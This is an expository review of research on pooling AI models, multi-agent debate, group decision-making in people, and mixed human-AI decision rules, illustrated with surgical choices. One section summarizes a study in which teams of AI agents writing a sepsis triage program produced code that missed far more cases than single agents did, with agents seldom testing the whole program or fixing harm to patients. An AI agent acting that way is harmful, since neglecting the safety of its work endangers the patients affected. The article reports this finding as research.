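If the models on a panel are chosen only for their accuracy, they may all make the same mistakes. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) add one model at a time, choosing the one whose answers give the most information about the truth beyond what the other members' answers already give.

The test of this method used 12 models and medical exam questions in yes-or-no form. Panels of five chosen with the method were wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for panels chosen by accuracy alone, which consisted mostly of OpenAI models. The best single model was wrong 16.9% of the time in one run. The method therefore seems to reduce the error rate by about half a percentage point compared with the best single model, with no improvement from choosing members by accuracy alone.

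Selecting models by penalizing similar answers did no better. This method added weak models early, and its error leveled off at about 17.3%. Very large panels also did worse, because 12 models can vote in 4,096 different patterns, and most of these are too rare to learn from.

Another approach keeps all the members but accounts for the dependence between their answers. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, by Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, applies this approach to models that grade content. In one example, two judges tend to agree when the true answer is no and disagree when it is yes. If both answer yes and a third judge answers no, the majority answer is yes. But the first two judges' agreement is evidence that the true answer is no, and it can outweigh the vote count.

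The method estimates these patterns from the votes, without using the right answers. It raised accuracy from 82.0% to 91.2% at rating search results and from 69.4% to 79.2% at detecting toxic content, compared with a weighted vote that assumes the judges are independent. These gains are large, but the comparison is between two ways of pooling and doesn't show whether the panel beat its best judge.

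### What average scores hide

A panel can be about as accurate on average as its best member and still make quite different mistakes. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) pooled 17 models that answer questions about images. A vote weighted by accuracy scored 86.7%, compared with 86.3% for the best model.

On 2.5% of the questions, the best model had a right answer but the majority did not. The best model scored 79% there and the vote scored zero, which put the panel about 2.0 percentage points behind overall. On another 7.1%, the best model was wrong but some other model was right. The vote scored 31% on those, which gained the panel about 2.2 points. The panel's small advantage was therefore the difference between a gain and a loss that were each much larger.

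Bugaud then gave each family of models a single vote, so that five closely related models could no longer dominate. This recovered 26% of the score on the questions where the majority had overruled the best model. But it lost 1.5 percentage points on the easy questions, and because these were 19 times as common, the loss canceled the gain. A later version that gave more weight to the stronger families improved the overall score by half a point.

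Few of the other studies report anything about the worst errors. Manrique and colleagues count the questions that every model missed, and Turkmen and colleagues show how often different numbers of models fail at once. Both count all mistakes equally, however harmful they would be. Fortuna and Bertalanič report that a single model's estimate was off by more than a factor of 100 between 30% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. But their main comparison of teams with single models uses the average error, with each error capped at five powers of ten.

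Hägele and colleagues, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, Douven, Aitchison and colleagues, Peng and colleagues, Balasubramanian and colleagues, and *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* all report their main results as averages. Squared-error scores penalize a confident mistake more than a hesitant one, but they don't account for the mistake's consequences.

### A panel as insurance against a poor advisor

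Comparing a panel with its best member may be unfair, because the best member is often known only afterwards. The majority on Colombian law lost to the best model by six percentage points, but it beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was only 74.6% across all 15. Suppose a lawyer identifies the best model with probability q and otherwise picks one of the 15 at random. The lawyer's expected accuracy is

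0.905q + 0.746(1 − q)

This equals the majority's 84.3% when q is about 0.61, so a lawyer who is less than about 61% sure of finding the best model would do better to follow the vote.

But few lawyers would choose at random from a list that includes old and small models. The four that beat the vote were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2. Picking one of these at random would have given an expected accuracy of 87.2%, so anyone who knew roughly which models were strong could have expected better results from picking one of them than from using the vote.

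Reputation may be a worse guide in other fields. When Douven switched to questions whose outcomes no model could have seen in training, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, rose from 14th to sixth. (With only 94 questions, some of this was probably chance.)

How well a panel protects against bad advice depends on how many of its members are poor and whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose a good model approves 10% of unnecessary operations, a poor one approves 40%, and the surgeon can't tell which is which. In the last column below, models of the same quality make identical mistakes, and the poor models also make every mistake the good ones make.

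| Panel | One model picked at random | Majority, independent errors | Majority, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two good models, one poor | 20% | 8% | 10% |
| One good model, two poor | 30% | 21% | 40% |

When two of the models are good, the majority answer is at least as safe as a good model's answer, whether or not the models' errors overlap. Compared with picking one model at random, following the majority prevents 10 to 12 of every 100 unnecessary operations. It is worth doing unless the extra consultations, or any extra refusals of necessary operations, outweigh that benefit.

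When two of the models are poor and their errors overlap, the majority approves everything they approve, so the surgeon would be safer picking one model at random. If the errors are independent, the panel is better than a random pick, but a surgeon with more than a 64% chance of identifying the good model would do better to consult that model alone.

Testing the models first often protects against relying on a poor one with less effort than using a panel. On 50 past patients with harmless tumors, a good model would recommend about 5 operations and a poor one about 20, which is usually enough to tell them apart. But telling models apart by their rare catastrophic errors could take thousands of cases, so a panel is most valuable for protecting against those errors, provided that its members don't all make them on the same cases.

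## Experiments on discussion in human groups and among AI models

Pooling treats each advisor's first answer as final. If advisors talk before they judge, a urologist can point out something the radiologist missed, but the two can also persuade each other of the same mistake. According to Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making*, people in groups often think of solutions none of them would have found alone, and they are more likely to notice and correct mistakes. Whether these benefits outweigh the harm seems to depend mostly on whether the advisors know different things.

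### Seeing other people's estimates

Lorenz and colleagues tested a very mild form of influence in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They asked 144 people simple factual questions and let them revise their estimates. On some questions, participants saw either the average of other people's answers or all the answers before revising, and on others they saw neither.

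Seeing other answers made people's estimates more similar without reducing the group's collective error. Bownds (2011), in *Social influence undermines "The Wisdom of Crowds"*, also quotes findings that the true value lay closer to the edge of the range of estimates, which made the range less useful to an outsider, and that people became more confident without becoming more accurate.

Both effects could mislead someone facing an irreversible choice. A surgeon will probably trust five advisors more if their estimates of the chance that a tumor is malignant fall between 70% and 75% than if they range from 40% to 90%. But if the advisors started far apart and converged only because they saw each other's numbers, the narrower range provides no extra evidence.

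*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls the finding surprising because earlier research had found that feedback in the form of statistics or arguments improved accuracy. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) offer a partial explanation in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They randomly assigned people to a control group, a decentralized network where everyone had similar influence, or a centralized network where one person had far more influence than the rest. They then compared people's first estimates with their revised ones. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, people estimated things such as calorie counts, and group accuracy improved in the decentralized networks but got worse in the centralized ones.

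Influence can improve a group's average guess if the people furthest from the truth revise the most. Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people guess 100, 130 and 160, for an average of 130. If the first person moves a tenth of the way toward the average and the third moves halfway, the guesses become 103, 130 and 145, and the average falls to 126. In a centralized network, the result depends on who is at the center. If the person who guessed 160 is at the center and the other two move halfway toward that guess, the average rises from 130 to 145. With the person who guessed 100 at the center, it falls to 115.

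In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that the effect of social influence depended on the combination of the network's centralization and the distribution of people's first estimates.

*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports experiments in which people exchanged answers anonymously. Accuracy depended strongly on whether a question was "tricky", meaning that people were likely to answer it confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning came from people who admitted to being undecided. A harmless tumor that looks exactly like cancer poses a tricky question. If all five advisors are confident that it is cancer, none of them has a reason to revise that answer.

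### Facts that only one person knows

People on a panel usually have different information as well as different opinions. Suppose four doctors all know the same three reasons to operate, and each also knows one reason against it that the others don't. Each doctor sees three reasons for surgery and one against, so all four vote to operate. But together they know three reasons for surgery and four against, so if the reasons are equally important, the unanimous vote is wrong.

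Psychologists call a group decision a hidden profile when each member's share of the information favors a worse option. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) explains that the group has to exchange and combine its information, because a vote or an average of individual preferences isn't enough. Stasser and Titus introduced the design in 1985 with a choice between candidates for student president. Collins reports in *Group decision making* that groups chose the best candidate 83% of the time when every member had all the information. They rarely did when the researchers divided the information to create a hidden profile.

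Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found in a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies that groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. The groups with divided information also spent much more of their discussion on facts that all members already had. *Consilience* (2026) connects this finding to similar failures in groups of AI models.

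Part of the reason is arithmetic. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know will come up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact that only one knows will come up 30% of the time.

Paying people for the right answer doesn't seem to solve the problem. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, offered money for choosing the best candidate, and groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing. Other experiments suggest that almost half of groups would fail even if members shared every fact, because people discount new facts that conflict with the preference they brought to the meeting.

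In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favored option, made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict. According to the paper, the benefit may be smaller when the shared facts are more misleading.

### Polarization and groupthink

Discussion can also make a group more extreme. In 1961 James Stoner asked people to advise fictional characters on risky choices, such as whether to leave a secure job for a new company that might fail. Participants stated the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the risk, first alone and then as a group. The groups accepted worse odds than their members had accepted on average.

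Later experiments found that some questions produced a shift toward caution instead. Discussion tends to push a group further in the direction its members already favored, a pattern psychologists now call group polarization. One explanation is that most of the arguments people hear support the majority's side. Another is that people want to be seen as holding the view the group admires, so they move a little further toward it than the others.

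Polarization can undermine a strict approval threshold. If three of five doctors favor surgery before a meeting, a rule requiring unanimity would stop the operation. But if the other two give in during the discussion, the operation goes ahead, even if nobody has learned anything new about the patient.

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), Irving Janis argued that close-knit groups under pressure can come to value agreement more than a realistic view of their options. Members keep their doubts to themselves and mistake each other's silence for consent. His main example was the American government's decision to support the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961.

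Janis's theory of groupthink as a whole has not held up well. He relied on case studies of known disasters, which makes it hard to tell whether successful groups behaved differently. In a 1993 review, Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller found little support for the complete model. In particular, close-knit groups don't consistently make worse decisions. Robert Baron argued in 2005 that the symptoms are real but much more common than Janis thought, and appear even in groups that meet few of Janis's conditions. A tumor board whose members barely know each other could therefore still suppress doubts.

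### One round of debate between AI models

The usual way to make AI models discuss a question is called multi-agent debate. With five models, it works like this:

1. Each model answers the question separately and explains its reasoning.
2. A program puts the five answers into a new prompt, together with the original question.
3. Each model reads this prompt and either keeps its answer or changes it.
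4. The program repeats the second and third steps for each further round, then takes the most common answer.

The first step already produces five independent answers, so a program could take the majority there and skip the debate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared the two methods using five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. These were the average accuracies for two different models:

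| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting without debate did best for both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. When a central agent combined all the answers into an updated one, accuracy was lower than for a single answer.

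Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent's belief is like an urn of balls. Suppose six balls stand for the right answer and four for the wrong one, so an agent gives the right answer 60% of the time. In each round, the agent adds a ball for every answer it sees, including its own. Five such agents will give three right answers and two wrong ones on average, bringing the urn to nine balls for the right answer and six for the wrong one, which is still 60%. The share of balls for the right answer may rise or fall in any particular debate, but on average it stays the same. Probability theorists call this kind of process a martingale.

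This proof assumes that models count answers and ignore the quality of the arguments. If right answers came with more convincing arguments than wrong ones, debate should help. The average accuracy of the individual models stayed roughly flat across rounds, so these small models were apparently not very good at telling good arguments from bad ones, though much stronger models might be.

In another test, Choi and colleagues made each model keep any right answer it gave. The Qwen model's accuracy rose to about 83% after five rounds. Nobody could do this in practice because it requires knowing the right answer. Part of the gain also comes from giving each model several chances to find that answer. In a practical version, models kept an answer when it matched the previous majority. Accuracy reached 75.2% after five rounds, better than ordinary debate but still below a simple vote.

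Some evidence favors debate. When Choi and colleagues gave the models different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, two rounds of debate scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for voting, a difference of only five questions out of 272. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that ending a debate by consensus improved performance by 2.8% on tests of knowledge, while ending it with a vote improved performance by 13.2% on tests of reasoning. These results compare ways to end a debate, so they don't show whether the models should have debated at all.

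The ophthalmology councils described earlier are more encouraging for high-stakes advice, since they gave harmful answers less often than individual models did. But that comparison can't separate the benefit of discussion from that of asking several models.

Discussion can also waste expertise. According to *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, teams of AI agents tend to compromise between expert and non-expert views even when they can tell who the expert is, and larger teams do this more. Compromising also makes it harder for a hostile member to mislead the team, so it helps when the unusual opinion comes from the worst advisor rather than the best.

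### Hidden profiles for AI models

In Choi and colleagues' tests, every model had the same question and facts, so the models had little information to exchange. Discussion should matter more when models have different facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested this with hidden profiles.

In one of their tasks, four agents have to choose between a hill and two towns. All four know that the towns have shelter and supplies, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to one town, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the other town, and the fourth knows that a fire has stopped the truck. No single fact rules out either town, but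 together they show that the hill is the right choice.

Li and colleagues first gave three tasks of this kind to people and to GPT-4.1:

| | Human groups | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts divided, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Facts divided, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| Everyone has all the facts | 60.4% | 73.3% |

Discussion helped both people and models, but neither came close to the accuracy they achieved when they had all the facts. GPT-4.1 was better than people at using complete information and worse at getting it from other agents.

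Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups with divided facts were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The best groups, made up of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, reached 67.1%. Being good at the tasks alone did not reliably make models good at them in groups. (Li and colleagues kept most of the tasks only after checking that GPT-4.1 agents usually failed without discussion, so the results don't show how often real panels face such problems. The models are also from 2025, and current ones may do better.)

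Discussion seemed to help less as agents were added. It improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, though most group sizes were tested on only a few tasks. Telling one of four agents to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%, so assigning a devil's advocate does not reliably help AI panels.

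Changing how the agents shared information worked much better. Li and colleagues compared several methods on 18 of the tasks:

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Short structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent starts by revealing all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In each of the two rounds of the structured exchange, every agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarized the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The gains may look larger than they would elsewhere, because free discussion did unusually badly on these 18 tasks (Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 55% on the full set). Even so, the failures came mostly from agents never mentioning facts, and much less from being unable to use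 them.

A surgeon can often avoid a hidden profile by giving every model the complete patient file. This is harder when some information is unrecorded and only some people know it, such as a nurse who remembers that the patient reacted badly to an earlier anesthetic. In that case, asking everyone to write down what they know before the discussion would probably help more than adding another model.

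### AI reviewers who read each other's reviews

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study in which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight AI models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences.

Together, the eight reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. This figure measures how closely the panel matches people, so it is different from the effective number of advisors, which depends on how independent the models are of each other.

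When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but did not become more consistent with the human assessments. Lorenz and colleagues had found much the same in people, whose estimates converged without becoming more accurate.

Wei and colleagues also had nine AI systems decide which papers to accept. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of the papers when they read the AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. After reading the AI reviews, all nine accepted one paper that the conference had rejected, but most of them rejected it after reading the human reviews. Because the nine systems relied on the same reviews, their unanimity was much weaker evidence than nine separate readings of the paper would have been.

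Part of the gap between 11.2% and 5.8% was to be expected, because the conferences had based their decisions on those same human reviews. Human ratings may also be wrong. King and Worthington (2026) found in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Some of the weaknesses that the models didn't mention may have been unimportant or mistaken.

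Human reviewers may also be losing their independence. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) finds that reviews of the same paper increasingly overlap in both content and wording. The overlap also rose among reviews that a detector did not flag as AI-written. The data can't show that AI caused the change, but two doctors who consult the same chatbot before a meeting could easily arrive with the same mistake.

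### Who is responsible for safety in a team of agents

When several advisors work together, each may assume that somebody else is checking. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine copies of the same Claude model in *Aligning AI Teams*.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and every missed case was fatal. The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These goals conflicted because 28 of the 100 patients in the test data had sepsis and the budget would pay for treating only 14, so staying within it would mean missing at least half of the cases.

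A single agent handled the whole job. In the team, a manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

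A model's gap on this task did not predict its gap on another. When the agents had to build a news recommender that would avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. Testing a model alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how safely a team of its copies will do a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when other people are present. Another AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Averaged across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but after accounting for these behaviors, the difference was 4 points and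 no longer statistically significant.

This is good evidence, but not proof. The model that read the transcripts had to quote evidence for its judgments, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which could have affected them. Diffusion of responsibility was also a weaker explanation for the recommender, where these behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

Many obvious remedies did not work reliably. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system was not enough either. A group chat helped somewhat with the sepsis task for two of the models.

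Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked much better, raising the share of sepsis cases caught to 26 percentage points above the ordinary team's. A document setting out the manager's safety requirements for the whole system raised it by 15 points, and the two together by 32. The document didn't lead agents to test more, so it probably worked by making them more cautious. The combination was also the most reliable fix for the recommender, though a gap of 8 points remained with Opus 4.6.

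These gains had a drawback, because catching more sepsis cases meant treating more patients. The experiment also used only Claude models and divided one job into parts, whereas each advisor on a panel judges the whole question. Five advisors who each assess the whole operation leave fewer parts of it unexamined. But each may check less carefully if they know that four others will assess it too, and the surgeon could get five quick opinions when one careful opinion would have been safer.

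### Agents that act for different people

The members of some panels represent different interests, such as those of a hospital, an insurer and a patient. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied AI agents in this position. They built 77 scenarios in which several people's requests compete for one resource, and compared a single coordinator acting for everyone with a team in which each person had a separate agent. On average, the teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings tested.

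In one setting, the agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The Claude Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams with messaging achieved 30%, and teams without it achieved 7%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

More communication didn't always help. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, agents had to find appointments for urgent patients. Opus 5 teams succeeded 69.5% of the time when their agents could message each other and 81.0% when they couldn't, perhaps because the shared patient notes already contained most of the information they needed. In scenarios where the facts arrived over several calls, at least one agent knew everything relevant for 80% of the patients that the messaging teams failed, so missing information was often not the problem.

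Paliskara and colleagues gave agents clear instructions not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, the success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

Another setting is closer to an irreversible choice because the agents had to commit to a group order or booking. One person in each group had made a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of the team runs that ended in a commitment, but in only 47% to 67% of those runs did the message reach the agent's working context before it acted.

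Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. With Opus 5, 73.1% of these runs honored the request, compared with 45.5% when they reran the cases unchanged. Allowing only a lead agent to check out gave 47.4%, hardly better than the unchanged rerun. A lead agent can help when no agent is taking responsibility, but it does little good if it hasn't read the objections either.

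### Where the comparison with people breaks down

People and AI models both tend to agree too early and to neglect facts that only one of them has, but probably for different reasons. A junior doctor may keep quiet because contradicting a senior colleague could be embarrassing or bad for their career, but a model has no career to damage. Li and colleagues found that the weaker models often agreed with the leading option before the missing facts had come up. Telling models that dissent is safe may therefore help less than requiring them to list the facts they have.

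Full disclosure also seems to work better for models than for people. When Li and colleagues made every agent reveal all its facts at the start, the groups were right more than 90% of the time, but almost half of human groups might still fail under similar conditions. The models may be less attached to their first preference, but the human and AI experiments used different tasks.

But people usually start out more independent than copies of one model. Becker's decentralized networks could improve because some members were much closer to the truth than others. Five copies of one model start with nearly the same knowledge and blind spots, so they have less independence to lose in a discussion but also much less to learn from each other.

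Models have a practical advantage over people because they can answer the same question again in a fresh conversation, while a person can't unlearn a colleague's opinion. A surgeon could collect the models' separate verdicts, let them exchange facts, and then ask for a second vote. If a 3–2 vote becomes 5–0, the surgeon should look for the new fact that changed the two dissenters' answers. If no new fact explains the change, the 5–0 vote deserves no more trust than the 3–2 vote.

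## Experiments with panels that mix people and AI

In most experiments that combine people with AI, one person sees one AI system's answer and then makes the decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, nearly all of this kind. On average, the human-AI pairs did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than the person alone.

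AI advice therefore helped people, but on average the stronger member would have done better deciding alone. People may not know in advance which member is stronger, just as they may not know which model on a panel is best.

The results varied with the task. When choosing among fixed options, pairs of a person and an AI did worse than their better member by 0.27 standard deviations. When creating something, such as a text or an image, they did better than that member by 0.19, though with only 34 results this could have been chance. The results varied even more with which member was stronger. Pairs beat the person by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was stronger.

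One of the studies used the same design for several tasks. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

Most of these systems are now very old. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, but the loss seems to persist with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), covered 420 papers on generative AI. Pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but worse than their better member by 0.35. Without the outliers, the shortfall was 0.20 and still statistically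 significant.

Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. That might be a promising way to organize a mixed panel, but the experiments differed in many other ways too. Only 54 of the experiments allowed a comparison with the better member of the pair, and the averages mix speed, accuracy and creative quality. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and people made only small checks.

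Results in medicine are similar. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report what they call preliminary evidence that clinicians working with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

### A second person breaks the tie

Someone who receives AI advice has to work out when to follow it. The hybrid confirmation tree avoids this by keeping the judgments separate:

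1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case without seeing the person's answer.
3. If they agree, their answer is the decision.
4. If they disagree, a second person judges the case independently, and that answer is the decision.

In this design, two people and an AI decide by majority vote, and the third member votes only if the first two disagree. At least one person always supports the final decision.

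Suppose each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability m, and their errors are independent. The tree is right if the first two are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

hm + h²(1 − m) + hm(1 − h)

With h = 0.7 and m = 0.8, this is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or 82.6%, which is better than the AI alone.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on 10 existing datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths found during colonoscopies, detecting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, they worked out what the tree would have decided using the AI's answer and each possible pair of people who had judged the case unaided. The tree was more accurate than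 people with AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled difference was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

Even when the AI explained its advice, the tree was still more accurate than the people who received it in 11 of 16 comparisons. It was less accurate in three, all on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tiebreakers.

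The tree's performance depends heavily on the tiebreaker's accuracy. With a highly accurate tiebreaker, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points for the weakest first judges and 5.6 points for the strongest, but with a weak one it did slightly worse. A hospital could therefore let junior doctors judge first and save its best specialists for the disagreements, which made up 20% to 49% of cases.

An earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compared the tree with a majority vote of three people. The tree was up to 10 points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But its advantage depends on people and the AI making different mistakes. In the paper's model, if their decisions are highly correlated, the tree can never beat both the AI alone and the human majority.

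Both papers reanalyze data from earlier experiments, whose participants didn't know their answers would be used to break ties. In practice, a second doctor would know that a colleague and an AI had disagreed, and might examine the case more carefully or try to guess who said what. The first doctor might also take less care, knowing that someone else could catch a mistake. The AI systems in *Beyond AI advice* were between 52% and 87% accurate and included ChatGPT 3.5, so the results may not apply to current models.

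### When the AI is wrong

The average combines two opposite results. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with AI advice when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time, and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong.

In 100 cases, the tree would therefore prevent about 8.0 errors where the AI is right (77 × 0.104) and add about 2.7 where it is wrong (23 × 0.119). If all errors are equally harmful, that is a good trade. The advantage disappears if an error in the AI-wrong cases costs about 2.9 times as much as one in the AI-right cases:

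(0.77 × 10.4) / (0.23 × 11.9) ≈ 2.9

This calculation is only an illustration, and Berger and colleagues did not estimate how much harm any of the errors would do. Removing a harmless kidney tumor does the same damage whether or not an AI recommended it, so the two kinds of errors are often equally harmful. The harm would differ if the AI tended to be wrong about the most dangerous cases, such as patients with rare conditions that seldom appear in its training data.

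Compared with AI advice, the tree was better at recognizing positive cases, such as cancers, in all 10 datasets, but better at recognizing negative cases in only half of them. If a positive diagnosis leads to surgery, the tree should miss fewer cancers, but it may not prevent unnecessary operations.

An alternative for irreversible actions is to stop whenever the person and the AI disagree, which is a unanimity rule for a panel of two. Berger and colleagues report enough detail to estimate how it would have done. The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The AI was right in 21% of all cases and the person in 13%. The tiebreaker chose the right answer in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but in only 47% of those where it was wrong. People with AI advice ended up right in 34% and 80% of these disagreements. Per 100 cases, this gives roughly:

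| | AI advice | Confirmation tree | Stop on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decision | 74 | 77 | 56 |
| Wrong decision | 26 | 23 | 10 |
| No decision yet | 0 | 0 | 34 |

Stopping avoids 13 of the tree's 23 wrong decisions but gives up 21 right ones. If the tiebreaker itself adds no burden, stopping is better when a wrong decision is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a stop (34/13). For a small kidney tumor, a stop might mean a biopsy or another scan in a few months, so stopping is probably worthwhile. For colorectal cancer, where delay may lead to deaths, the tiebreaker could be the better choice.

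These figures are averages over very different tasks, and they don't quite match the paper's other results. They put the tree 3.5 points ahead of AI advice instead of 4.45, and would lower the break-even ratio from 2.9 to about 1.8. They also don't show how many of the 10 remaining errors were false acceptances.

Neither rule catches those 10 errors, because the person and the AI agree on the wrong answer. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in only about 7 cases. A second person would not help unless the rule also sent some of the cases where the two agree for review.

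A hospital could reduce false acceptances by making the AI stricter. Berger and colleagues point out that developers can adjust how an AI system trades one kind of error against the other, which is much harder with people. In the tree, a stricter AI would send more proposed operations to the second doctor, who could still overrule it.

### Advice from several AIs at once

People can also consult several models and then decide for themselves. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AI advisors on 50 cases each. The participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. They answered alone, read each AI's prediction and explanation, then answered again.

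Accuracy was higher with three advisors than with one on two of the tasks. It rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for income, or about one and a half more right answers out of 50, and from 64% to 68% for dating. It did not change significantly for reoffending. Five advisors helped no more than three on any task.

Disagreement among the five advisors seems to explain part of this. Participants' accuracy rose after a 4–1 split but not after a 3–2 split. Some participants found such splits confusing. A 3–2 vote is also no stronger evidence than one advisor's opinion, even when the advisors are independent.

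Unanimous advice was very persuasive even when it was wrong. The table shows how often participants who had started with the right answer kept it when most of the three AIs gave the wrong one:

| Task | All three AIs wrong | Two of three AIs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

Unanimity also made people more willing to accept good advice. In the income task, participants who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 90% of the time when all three AIs recommended it, compared with 46% when one dissented. Unanimous panels were usually right, so following them usually helped. But when every model is wrong, the person's own judgment is the last check against error, and these participants often abandoned it for the panel's answer.

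The advisors were simple decision trees rather than language models, each exactly 70% accurate, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. All the trees for a task were trained on samples of the same 500 cases. Only about 30 people took part in each combination of task and panel size, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from five advisors. It also doesn't show how people would treat a unanimous panel of much stronger models, which they might well trust even more.

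### Physicians and models in the same vote

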